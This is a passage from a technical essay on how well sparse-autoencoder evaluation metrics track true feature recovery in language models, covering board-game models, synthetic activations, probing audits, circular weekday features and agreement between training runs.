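Concepts can rank in opposite orders depending on whether their latents are compared with a dense probe or with the latents of an SAE whose random encoder was frozen. Suppose the best latent for French is 97% accurate, a dense probe gets 99%, and the best latent in the frozen-encoder SAE gets 96%. For inflation, the figures are 80%, 92% and 62%. The French latent is the better detector and nearly matches the dense probe, but training the encoder improved accuracy by only one point. The inflation latent is a mediocre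 detector, but it is 18 points more accurate than the best frozen-encoder latent, so it is much stronger evidence that the SAE learned to isolate something.

Kantamneni and colleagues recognise that answering the first question cannot settle the second, because even a dictionary of a model's true features might give probes only a mild advantage over ordinary methods. A dense probe trained on enough labelled examples can find the direction for French without a dictionary, so it gains little from one that contains that direction.

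## Checking the metric where the true features are known

Researchers want a higher recovery score to mean that an SAE has captured more of the model's true features. Beating the baselines shows only that a latent's score is not due to luck or to the size of the dictionary. To test whether the score has the intended meaning, researchers need a system whose features they already know. They can then train many SAEs on it, measure directly how well each one matches those features, and check whether the recovery metric ranks the SAEs in the same order.

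### Chess and Othello

Board games come close to providing such a system. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses two small language models, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each model is given only a list of moves and predicts the next one, which is hard without keeping track of the board. The chess model's predictions are legal 99.8% of the time, and linear probes recover the positions of the pieces from its activations almost perfectly.

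A short program can label every position exactly. For chess, Karvonen and colleagues defined 768 properties, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares, such as a white knight on f3. They also added properties that matter for strategy, such as whether the player to move is in check. For Othello, they defined 128 properties, one for each colour on each square.

Their first score, coverage, resembles probe loss but uses F1. For each property, they find the latent with the highest F1, then average over the properties:

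$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\max_{i,t} F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

Here $G$ is the set of properties. Under $\phi_{i,t}$, latent $i$ counts as firing when its value exceeds $t$ times its maximum, where $t$ takes ten values from 0 to 0.9.

The second score, board reconstruction, lets many latents contribute. On 1,000 games, the researchers find every latent that has a precision of at least 0.95 for some property. On another 1,000 games, they predict that a property holds whenever any of its precise latents fires, then compute the F1 of the whole predicted board. For example, a latent that fires only when there is a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3 helps reconstruction because it is precise for both pieces, though it does little for coverage because its recall for each is low.

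These are the best scores for the positions of the pieces:

| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A more detailed table in the paper gives lower chess scores, 0.41 and 0.67, for SAEs on the trained model. The SAEs captured much of the board, but often in latents for combinations of pieces. A test that allowed only one latent per property would have missed most of this.

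Both scores rose when the dictionary grew from 4,096 to 8,192 latents, while older measures based on L0 and the model's predictions differed little between the two sizes. Karvonen and colleagues took this as a sign that their scores detect real improvements. This is weak support because it assumes the larger dictionary was better.

The results for separate chess properties show how misleading a high score can be:

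| Property | Coverage, trained model | Coverage, random model |
|---|---|---|
| The player to move is in check | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| A special pawn capture, en passant, is legal | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| The player still has both bishops | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| The player still has a queen | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The score of 0.96 for the queen is only slightly above the 0.93 that an SAE gets on a model that has learned nothing. Players tend to lose their queens late in the game, so a latent that tracks the move number predicts this property well. For the same reason, Karvonen and colleagues left out pieces still on their starting squares. When they included these pieces, the reconstruction score of an SAE on the chess model's first layer rose from 0.01 to 0.52, even though that layer holds very little information about the board.

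### The board is known, but the model's features are not

Researchers still choose the properties. Earlier work on these models had found that linear probes fail if the labels are "white" and "black" but succeed if they are "mine" and "yours", relative to the player to move. Karvonen and colleagues therefore used only activations from just before White's move, when the two kinds of label coincide. If they had used every move and labelled the pieces white and black, an SAE could have recovered the model's own features perfectly and still scored badly. One latent they found seemed to fire for a knight on either e2 or e7, which are the same square seen from opposite sides of the board.

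The model may also not represent some of the properties. Linear probes reached an F1 of only 0.68 for forks, where one piece attacks two others at once, and 0.67 for pins, where a piece can't move without exposing its king. The SAEs' coverage of 0.38 for forks and 0.33 for pins may therefore be due more to the model than to the SAEs.

*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that features are far denser in Othello models than in ordinary language models, because an Othello model needs many of them at once to describe a board. SAEs depend on sparsity, so results from Othello may not carry over to ordinary language models.

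### Activations built from known features

To know the features themselves, researchers can build the activations from scratch. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, did this with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature is a random direction, adjusted slightly to reduce overlap with the others. To produce one activation, their program does the following:

1. It draws a random number for each feature, with some correlation between features, and switches on the features whose numbers exceed their thresholds. The thresholds make some features common and others rare, with base rates from 40% of activations down to 0.05%.
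2. It gives each active feature a random strength.
3. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees like the one that leads from "animal" to "dog" to "golden retriever". A feature can be active only if its parent is, and at most one child of each parent can be active. A stronger parent also makes its child stronger.
4. It multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength, adds up the results and adds a constant offset.

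About 34 features are active at a time. The data contain rare features, correlated features and features that imply others, which lead to missing, merged and absorbed latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

They use two scores to compare an SAE with the truth. The first pairs latents with features one to one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total cosine similarity, and takes the average:

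$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(n, N)}\sum_{(j,i)} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

Here $n$ is the number of latents, $N$ is the number of features, $w_j$ is a latent's decoder direction and $d_i$ is the direction of the feature paired with it, both of length 1. MCC stands for mean correlation coefficient, but "matched cosine similarity" describes it better. If a latent has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with its paired feature, only about half of the squared length of the latent's direction ($0.7^2 = 0.49$) lies along the feature.

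The second score, firing F1, tests whether latents are active at the right times. Each latent is compared with the true feature that its direction matches best. Any value above zero counts as a firing, and the score is the F1 against the feature's true activity, averaged over the latents. Several latents can match the same feature, so an SAE could score well while covering few features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore also report how many different features the latents match.

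### What trained SAEs fail to recover

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs of five designs, each with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. They chose this size because an SAE for a large language model presumably also has fewer latents than the model has features.

No design came close to perfect recovery. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with a firing F1 that peaked at about 0.88. Logistic regression probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so a linear method could find the information. The comparison favours the probes somewhat, because they had labels and a separately tuned threshold for each feature, while a latent counted as firing at any value above zero. Raising L0 made latents less likely to miss a feature when it was present, but more likely to fire when it was absent.

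Reconstruction quality again predicted feature recovery poorly. Matryoshka SAEs' latents matched the true features best, even though these SAEs reconstructed activations badly. Matching Pursuit SAEs showed the opposite pattern. Their encoder picks latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits the part of the activation not yet explained. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed activations better but matched the features worse, because the encoder used accidental overlaps between directions. This supports Bricken and colleagues' decision to keep the encoder weak.

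Every synthetic feature is a direction, so the SAEs' failures here can't be due to features that aren't directions, which is how researchers sometimes explain failures on language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the SAEs' design and training are at fault. However, an SAE with 4,096 latents cannot represent 16,384 features separately, and minimising squared error favours latents that mix several of them. Their result is therefore strong evidence about SAEs that are too small for their data, but weaker evidence about SAEs in general.

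Recovery can also depend sharply on the SAE's settings. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues on a model with known features. Using a similarity of 0.9 as the criterion, they found that a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the features at K = 20 but only 24.2% at K = 30. The survey cautions that this experiment does not measure the recovery of rare features of language.

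### Whether probing scores follow true quality

Chanin used the synthetic features to audit SAEBench. The audit covered 35 SAEs (five designs, each at seven values of L0) and 92 probing tasks, such as "is feature 1,347 active?" Some tasks combined features, as in "is feature 12 or feature 123 active?", because a human concept may correspond to several features.

The audit assumes that an SAE with 4,096 latents learns roughly the 4,096 most common features. Tasks about rarer features serve as negative controls, since success on a feature the SAE hasn't learned cannot be evidence that the SAE is good.

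The table gives the rank correlation between probing accuracy and each measure of true quality. The correlation is 1 if the two measures rank the SAEs in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

| Task | MCC, 1 latent | MCC, 16 latents | Firing F1, 1 latent | Firing F1, 16 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One common feature | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.31 | −0.22 |
| Combination of common features | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
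| Combination of common and rarer features | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| One rarer feature (control) | 0.01 | 0.19 | −0.35 | −0.37 |
| Combination of rarer features (control) | −0.29 | −0.22 | −0.25 | −0.53 |

The correlation of 0.70 is the best evidence so far that one-latent recovery scores are meaningful. SAEs whose directions matched the true features more closely generally scored higher on those features, while the control stayed at 0.01. The correlation with firing F1 is much weaker, at 0.31. With 35 SAEs, it would have to be about 0.33 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

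Probes don't use the decoder, but their scores can still follow MCC because ordinary training usually produces a good decoder alongside a good encoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, five-latent probing accuracy barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857, while the RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. A probing score is therefore evidence about the decoder only if the SAE was trained in the usual way.

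Probing can also fail to distinguish better SAEs from worse ones when the features are easy to detect. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE was over 99% accurate on single common features, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Easy concepts could cause the same problem in a language model, since a set of tasks that every SAE passes can't show which SAE is best.

Chanin repeated the audit on three variants of the synthetic model, each with only five trained SAEs. Across all SAEs in each panel, including deliberately degraded ones, MCC and 16-latent probing stayed positively correlated for common features. But on the variants with more frequent or more variable firing, the control correlation rose to 0.73 and 0.67. This is likely partly because latents for common features can stand in for rarer features that often accompany them. A latent for inflation could similarly get credit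 for a concept that merely tends to appear in the same articles.

### Why a probe does not penalise excess firing

Suppose a feature is present in 10 of 1,000 activations. A latent has the value 5 on those 10, 1 on 90 others, and 0 on the rest. If any value above zero counts as a firing, the latent's precision is 10% and its F1 is 0.18. But a probe on the latent's value $z$ gives the feature a probability of $\sigma(wz + b)$, which equals one half at $z = -b/w$. With $w = 10$ and $b = -30$, the threshold is 3, and the probe classifies all 1,000 activations correctly.

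The probe learns its own threshold, so it ignores the 90 weak firings. This makes probe loss a lenient metric. Coverage in the board-game experiments is lenient in the same way, because it uses the best of ten thresholds.

This leniency hardly matters for reconstruction, because weak firings contribute little to it. But someone who reads the texts on which this latent fires would find the concept in only one in ten, and could not tell that from the probing score.

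Because probing is lenient, it is also a poor guide to the right L0. In four of the five designs, firing F1 fell steadily as L0 rose, while MCC stayed level or increased. Probing accuracy follows MCC more closely than it follows F1, so it does little to show when an SAE has too many active latents. *Sparse but Wrong* used probes to estimate that an L0 of about 200 suits Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, so that estimate may be too high. Also reporting F1 at a fixed threshold would reveal the excess firing.

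### Two tests that fail the audit

Targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, which ablate latents and measure the effect on a probe, did much worse than ordinary probing. Chanin built synthetic versions of both. Targeted probe perturbation tracked quality better on the control groups, whose features the SAEs had supposedly not learned, than on groups of common features. With ten latents ablated, the correlation with MCC was 0.42 for the control groups and −0.03 for the common features. With 100 ablated, it was 0.75 and 0.46.

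For spurious correlation removal, Chanin included a perfect SAE whose latents were the true features. With ten latents ablated, it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. One possible reason is that a perfect SAE needs only one latent for the unwanted attribute, so ablating ten also removes nine that represent something else. An SAE that spreads the attribute over ten latents would not have this problem. The correlation between score and MCC was 0.65 with ten latents ablated but −0.64 with 500, meaning that better SAEs tended to score lower with 500 ablated.

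The correlation for ten latents also varied from 0.90 to −0.10 between variants of the synthetic model, so a favourable result on one kind of data may not hold on another. On Gemma 2 2B, spurious correlation removal got worse during training for two of four SAEs even when only ten latents were ablated, so the problem also occurs outside extreme settings.

### Noise and small differences

A metric could follow true quality on average and still be too noisy to compare two SAEs. For one-latent probing, Chanin derives a smallest reliable difference of 0.035 with five datasets and 0.004 with 113. These thresholds are calculated from $s$, the standard deviation of scores over repeated runs on the same SAE. The difference between two scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$. Because $s$ is estimated from only five runs, a 95% test requires a difference of 2.78 times that standard deviation,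 or about $3.93s$.

The same calculation gives 0.004 for RAVEL's combined score but 0.083 for targeted probe perturbation with 50 latents ablated. The average score on that test was 0.094, so an SAE would have to score almost twice as high as an average one before a single comparison could show that it was better.

These figures cover only randomness in the evaluation. Retraining an SAE from a different starting point adds more randomness, because it produces a different SAE. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma 2 2B, three times each. The versions differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes were used at each training step, the kind of small change that researchers often want to evaluate. In the standard one-latent probing test, the choice of version accounted for 5% of the variation in scores and the starting point for 71%. A different version scored highest in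 each of the three rounds of training, although this would happen more than a third of the time by chance.

With 113 datasets, the version accounted for 27% of the variation and the starting point for 8%. Most of the rest was fluctuation between checkpoints of the same training run. Only seven of the 34 scores in the audit clearly distinguished the versions. Four were basic measures such as reconstruction error. The other three were RAVEL's combined score and the larger probing test's scores with one latent and with five.

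The metrics agreed more about SAEs that differed more. The average correlation between the metrics' rankings was 0.44 for four SAEs of two designs and two values of L0, but only 0.08 for the four similar Matryoshka versions. SAEBench can therefore identify large differences in quality, but a small improvement in one run is poor evidence that a new design is better.

Researchers still report the scores that did badly in the audit. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes ablation tests and one-latent probing in a table that compares SAEs trained on different amounts of data. In one group, the probing scores run from 0.706 to 0.735, although the largest amount of data is dozens of times the smallest. That range is narrower than 0.035, so if the noise resembles that in the audit, these scores can't show whether the extra data helped.

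### Planting a concept in a language model

Synthetic activations have known features, but they don't come from language. Researchers could get some of the same knowledge about a real language model, whose features are otherwise unknown, by deliberately training a concept into it.

Researchers could, for example, write thousands of news reports about the fictional country of Norland, in which the central bank changes its name in any year when prices rise by more than 10%. A model that learns to predict the name has to distinguish those years from others. The researchers would have exact labels for the concept, price rises above 10%, and would know that it affects the model's output. They could also train a second copy of the model on reports in which the name changes at random. If the best latent for the concept scored equally well in both copies, its score could not be evidence of what the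 model had learned from the rule.

Researchers still wouldn't know how the model represents the rule. It might use one direction, several directions or a memorised list of years. They could use additional training to force the concept into a direction of their choice, but the result would be less like the features models develop by themselves.

Related experiments have some of these properties. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes a test with 512 concepts planted in synthetic activations for three imaginary models of different widths. A single dictionary shared by all three models recovered the concepts better than a separate SAE for each, and the advantage was clearest for the narrowest model. However, no language model had learned these concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also mention InterpBench, which provides synthetic models for testing methods that trace a network's computation, but they say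 it isn't directly applicable to SAEs.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses real language models and defines each concept as a word in a grammatical position, such as "actor" as the subject of a sentence. The score is the probability that a latent is more active on an example with the concept than on one without it. As expected, TopK SAEs scored lower than SAEs trained to match the labels. But the researchers chose these concepts instead of training them into the models, so a low score could mean a model doesn't represent a word and its position as one feature.

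### What carries over to real models

In both synthetic data and language models, Matryoshka SAEs have good latents but poor reconstruction, Matching Pursuit SAEs have the reverse, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform about equally well, and SAEs do worse than supervised probes. This agreement makes the synthetic model useful for comparing designs. However, researchers already knew of these patterns when they built the model, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

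Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound, since a design that fails when every feature is a direction is unlikely to work on a language model. Success on the benchmark would show much less, because real features may be curves or more complicated shapes. Even the argument from failure assumes that the synthetic data are no harder than real activations. They could be harder, because a trained network might arrange its features so that those that often occur together overlap less, whereas the synthetic features point in nearly random directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features, amount of overlap or strength of correlation for a real model.

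Exact figures are therefore unlikely to transfer. An F1 of 0.88 on synthetic features doesn't imply a similar F1 on Gemma, and the correlation of 0.70 between probing and MCC might be higher or lower there. Arguments that depend only on how a test works are more likely to transfer. For example, a probe that sets its own threshold will miss weak excess firing in any model.

Some tests cannot be checked on synthetic data. RAVEL needs a language model that gives different answers after an edit, and tests of automatic descriptions need text to describe. Synthetic activations also have no tokens to pool, and their labels contain no mistakes.

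The labels in the synthetic tasks are the true features or simple combinations of them, so the audit can show that an SAE with better latents tends to score higher when the tasks correspond to real features. With a language model, researchers base the tasks on concepts such as inflation or business news, and the synthetic data can't show whether the model has features for those concepts.

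## Human concepts as ground truth

People choose the concepts in a recovery test, and the model may not represent the world in the same terms. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their metric "leans on strong assumptions about what kinds of features are natural". To count a missing inflation latent against an SAE, a researcher has to assume that the model distinguishes inflation from neighbouring subjects, that it uses a single variable to do so, that this variable lies along one direction at the layer under study, and that its boundaries roughly match the labels. A model could predict economic news very well even if any of these assumptions were false.

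### What a failed test leaves open

Suppose the best latent for inflation correctly classifies only 68% of a balanced set of 1,000 texts. The SAE may be at fault, but the model may also lack the concept, the labels may be wrong, or the definition of inflation may not match anything the model represents. To narrow this down, researchers can train a dense probe on the same activations and ask the model whether each text describes a general rise in prices.

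| Dense probe | Model's answers | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The SAE lacks a latent for information that the model has |
| Good | Poor | The information is present, but the model doesn't use it for this question |
| Poor | Good | The model works out the answer at another layer or token, or stores it in a form that a linear probe can't read |
| Poor | Poor | The model lacks the concept, or the labels are bad |

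If the probe gets 93% and the model 94%, the first row applies. The researchers should still read the texts on which the probe and the model agree with each other but not with the label. If there are 40 such texts and every label is wrong, correcting them can change the latent's accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. Bad labels therefore can't explain a 25-point gap, and the SAE is the most likely cause.

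A model's wrong answers about a concept don't prove that it lacks a representation of that concept. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found orderly representations of weekdays and months inside GPT-2. Yet the model correctly completed only 8 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and 10 of 144 similar prompts about months. Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers.

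A right answer doesn't prove that the representation exists in the activations the SAE received, either. The question prompts the model to work out whether the text is about inflation, but those activations came from text without the question. Similarly, a person can work out that 91 is divisible by seven when asked, even if they didn't notice it when they first read the number.

Even the first row doesn't establish that the model has a single feature for "inflation". A dense probe can combine any directions in the activation, so it may have combined features that the model represents separately.

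### Inflation as a combination of features

A model might have one feature for things that rise, one for prices, and one for the economy as a whole. A text would be about inflation when all three are present. For simplicity, let each feature be present in half of all texts, independently of the others, and let an SAE have a perfect latent for each. A dense probe can add up the three values and set its threshold at 2.5, which detects inflation without error. Each latent fires on every text about inflation, but only a quarter of the texts on which it fires are about inflation. The recovery test therefore gives the SAE a poor score, even though the SAE has found all three of the model's features.

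Intervening on the model may not show whether it has a dedicated inflation direction. Pushing the activation along the sum of the three directions could change the model's prediction for Norland's central bank from "cut" to "raise", just as pushing it along a dedicated inflation direction would.

A comparison of averages would say more. Researchers could collect four kinds of text, about prices rising across the economy, prices falling across the economy, coffee getting dearer and coffee getting cheaper. If the model only adds up separate features, the average activations $\bar{a}$ should satisfy

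$$\bar{a}_{\text{general rise}} = \bar{a}_{\text{general fall}} + \bar{a}_{\text{coffee rise}} - \bar{a}_{\text{coffee fall}}$$

A consistent remainder would suggest a component that appears only when prices in general rise, as expected of a dedicated inflation feature. The remainder could also come from vocabulary, since only text about a general rise in prices is likely to contain the word "inflation". If there is no remainder, the model might still combine the features at a later layer.

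The best reply to this difficulty is that researchers can revise their concepts. Makelov and colleagues got poor results when they described sentences by the order of the names, but good results when they used the names' roles instead. A failed test can therefore prompt researchers to look for a better description. However, each new description is another chance to match some latent by luck, so researchers need to test the final one on fresh texts.

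### Inflation as a quantity

The model might instead store the rate of inflation as a number along one direction. Suppose a latent tracks this number exactly, with the value 0 on texts about low inflation, 1 on moderate and 2 on high, and the three kinds of text are equally common. If the hypothesised concept is "high inflation", the one-latent probe can reach a loss arbitrarily close to zero. If the concept is "moderate inflation", the best loss is 0.637, the chance level for a concept present in a third of the texts. The probe's probability can only rise or only fall as the latent's value increases, so it cannot be highest at the middle value.

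The same latent therefore recovers one concept perfectly and another not at all, depending on the cutoff the researcher chooses. If the texts state a rate, researchers can fix this fairly simply by measuring how well the latent's value follows that rate instead of using yes-or-no labels.

### Weekdays and months on a circle

Other concepts may need more than one direction. A two-dimensional feature could just be two ordinary features side by side, so Engels and colleagues use a definition that excludes this case. They call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that vary independently, as the latitude and longitude of places might, or into parts that are never active together, as features for different dog breeds might be. A feature is irreducible if no rotation does either. Points spread around a circle are close to irreducible, because the horizontal position limits the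 vertical position and both are usually nonzero.

An SAE is unlikely to represent such a circle with just two latents. Both would often have to be active at once, which sparsity training discourages, so the SAE tends to learn many latents that each point towards a different part of the circle. Engels and colleagues used this tendency to find circular features. They grouped latents with similar decoder directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the shape of the result. In GPT-2 they found circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century. These groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 on their measures of irreducibility.

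They also showed that larger models use the circles. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In the early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a prompt about that day.

A one-latent test can still give an SAE a perfect score on weekdays. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the projection onto Monday's direction is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and negative for the other four. A threshold of 0.8 therefore separates Monday from every other day. Seven such latents, one for each day, would pass all seven tests, and a researcher might conclude that the model has seven unrelated features. The results would not show the order of the days, which the model needs to count forward from Monday.

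*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) gives a reason to take the seven latents more seriously. Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation slightly towards Sunday, as if the circle represented continuous time. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gupta and colleagues found that clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by similar amounts.

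They then moved the activation halfway to the next day and asked the model to predict an hour. The prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large push along a separate early-to-late direction changed it by one to two hours. When a prompt expressed doubt between two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed on one day's side instead of settling between the two. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. They caution that weekdays are themselves discrete, so a concept that varies continuously, such as colour, might behave differently. The rate of inflation is also continuous, so it might behave differently too.

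Counting groups of latents would solve part of the problem. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes how an SAE can capture a curved structure with a fixed group of latents whose directions span the space that contains it. Engels and colleagues have some evidence that this happens. They used the plane defined by the weekday group at layer 8 of Mistral 7B to intervene at layer 6, and it still worked well. A plane fitted directly to labelled activations at layer 8 had almost no effect at layer 6.

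### What each SAE design can find

Whether an SAE finds a concept also depends on the shape of the region in which its latents can fire. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out this shape for three designs. ReLU and JumpReLU latents each fire on one side of a flat boundary through the activation space, so they can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates it from everything else. In a TopK SAE, whether a latent fires depends on the values of the other latents, and its region looks like a set of pyramids that meet at a point. This suits concepts that differ in angle. But TopK gives every activation the same number of active latents, which amounts to assuming that every concept has the same number of dimensions.

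| Design | Concepts that no flat boundary separates | Concepts with different numbers of dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | No | Yes |
| JumpReLU | No | Yes |
| TopK | To some extent, if they differ in angle | No |

Hindupur and colleagues report that SAEs missed concepts that didn't fit the SAEs' assumptions, both in synthetic data and in real activations. Their own design, SpaDE, allows for both properties and found concepts the others had missed. They conclude that no design is best for every model and concept, so a researcher who fails to find inflation with one design has reason to try another.

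The probe-loss metric of Gao and colleagues also assumes that a flat boundary can separate each concept. Its probe uses latent values from before the TopK step, so it can score perfectly only on such concepts, whatever the SAE's design. If competition between latents allows a TopK SAE to isolate a concept that no flat boundary separates, probe loss would reflect this only if the probe used the values after TopK.

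### Concepts nobody has listed

Researchers train SAEs without labels partly because they hope to find things they would not have thought to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that SAEs are most useful for this purpose. In the work they reviewed, SAEs lost to simple baselines mainly when the researcher supplied a concept and used the SAE to detect it or steer a model towards it. SAEs succeeded on tasks where the aim was to discover concepts.

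In one successful study of which headlines attract readers, Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on numerical representations of texts, selected the latents that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks. This method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than topic models or prompting a language model for ideas. Concepts like surprise were "unknown" only in the sense that the researchers did not know in advance that they would predict engagement.

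In the other success, Jack Lindsey and colleagues used a close relative of the SAE to study a model writing a rhyming couplet. They found a unit for "rabbit" that was active as soon as the first line had ended in "grab it". The second line ended in "rabbit", which suggested that the model had chosen the word in advance, and interventions confirmed this. A list of expected concepts would probably not have included the last word of a line the model had yet to write.

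Peng and colleagues add that discovery can tolerate unreliable latents. Once a latent has led researchers to a hypothesis about surprise, they can label the headlines for surprise directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE. This protects against false discoveries but not missed ones, because later checks won't reveal a hypothesis that never came up for lack of a surprise latent.

Recovery tests are useful because they measure omissions. An SAE that lacks latents for many known concepts probably lacks latents for many unknown ones too. However, the known concepts are a biased sample, because people tend to list common concepts with short names, and an SAE is more likely to lack latents for rare ones. A recovery rate of 90% on a list may well overstate the rate for other concepts.

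A closer test of discovery would use a dataset in which the outcome depends on a known concept, such as inflation. Researchers could give the dataset to someone who doesn't know this and count how many latents that person has to examine before suggesting inflation. This still relies on a known concept, but it tests whether the SAE would have led anyone to it.

### Optimising for a fixed list

Once a list is public, developers can improve their scores on it without improving the SAE. Probe loss is easy to exploit in this way. A developer could add 61 rows to the encoder of a TopK SAE with 32,768 latents, one for each concept used by Gao and colleagues, with the weights of a dense probe for that concept. The developer could then scale the new rows down until TopK never selects them. Since the one-latent probe can scale them up again, the SAE would do as well as a dense probe on all 61 concepts.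 Its reconstructions and 99.8% of its latents would be unchanged.

A team can also inflate its score without dishonesty, which is harder to notice. If it tries 20 designs and publishes the one with the best score, it has selected partly for luck. With noise as large as Chanin measured in one-latent probing, the best of 20 equally good designs would typically score about 0.017 above their average.

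To avoid testing an SAE on the same concepts used to tune it, a team can choose its design on half of the list and report results on the other half. The halves should contain different kinds of concepts, because an SAE tuned on 11 two-word phrases will probably do well on 10 more. Better still, people who had no part in training the SAE could write new concepts after the team has fixed its design.

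### Why a list is still evidence

These objections weaken conclusions drawn from one failure more than conclusions drawn from many. Suppose that a good SAE would miss 30% of the concepts on a list, because the model doesn't represent them as single features, and that a poor SAE would miss 60%. A single miss is only twice as likely with the poor SAE, but 12 misses out of 20 are about 47 times as likely.

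That figure assumes the misses are independent. If ten of them share one cause, such as a dictionary too small for two-word phrases, they count for little more than a single miss. A varied list of concepts therefore provides more evidence than a long one. Misses are most informative when there is separate evidence that the model uses the concept, as there is for weekdays in Mistral 7B.

Comparing SAEs requires weaker assumptions than judging a single SAE. If a model has no single feature for whether an answer is correct, every SAE trained on the same layer will do badly on that concept, so the concept will hardly affect their ranking. In the audit on synthetic features, SAEs with more accurate directions generally got better probing scores, which supports using the scores for comparison. The argument works best for SAEs of the same design. When designs differ, a list of concepts that can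 be separated by flat boundaries could favour one design even if another would do better on the model's remaining features.

### Agreement between training runs

Some tests avoid human concepts. If SAEs find features that exist in the model, two SAEs that start from different random weights should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents of two such SAEs one to one to maximise total similarity. They did this separately for the encoder rows and the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

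For SAEs with about 33,000 latents on Pythia-160M, 42% of latents were shared, compared with 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Even among nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in any one appeared in none of the others. Leask and colleagues had found much closer agreement, but Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier high figures came from smaller ReLU SAEs, a design they also found more stable than TopK. They recommend treating an SAE's latents as a useful way of dividing up the activation space, not as a complete list of the model's features.

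Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They average the similarity of the paired decoder directions, without a threshold, and report about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. This may be consistent with the lower figures, since the average would also be 0.80 if 60% of latents matched perfectly and the other 40% had a similarity of 0.5.

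Their best argument for using agreement between runs as a substitute for similarity to the true features comes from synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions. Both measures rose together during training. TopK SAEs reached a similarity of 0.97 with the true features, and ReLU SAEs 0.63. But the SAEs had exactly as many latents as there were features, and the TopK SAEs also had the correct L0. Nobody knows the number of features or the correct L0 for a language model. Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs when trained on language models.

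Different training runs can also agree without giving any insight into the model. A dictionary made of the activation's own 768 channels would be identical in every run, so it would get a perfect agreement score. Training can even push different runs towards the same mistake, such as the mixed latents that result when L0 is too low.

Disagreement between runs doesn't prove that their latents are meaningless. Two runs could each find a different part of a long list of true features. They could also describe one two-dimensional feature in different ways. Suppose each run covers the plane of a circle with three latents 120° apart, and the second run's latents are rotated by 60° from the first's. The nearest pairs then have a similarity of 0.5, so Paulo and Belrose's rule would count none as shared, although both runs have found the same plane. Each latent in one run also points directly away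 from a latent in the other, so the two would fire on opposite sides of the circle. Song and colleagues' measure would still give these runs a perfect score, because it ignores the sign of the similarity.

Something like this may be common. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* cites work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that latents that change between runs cluster in subspaces that stay the same.

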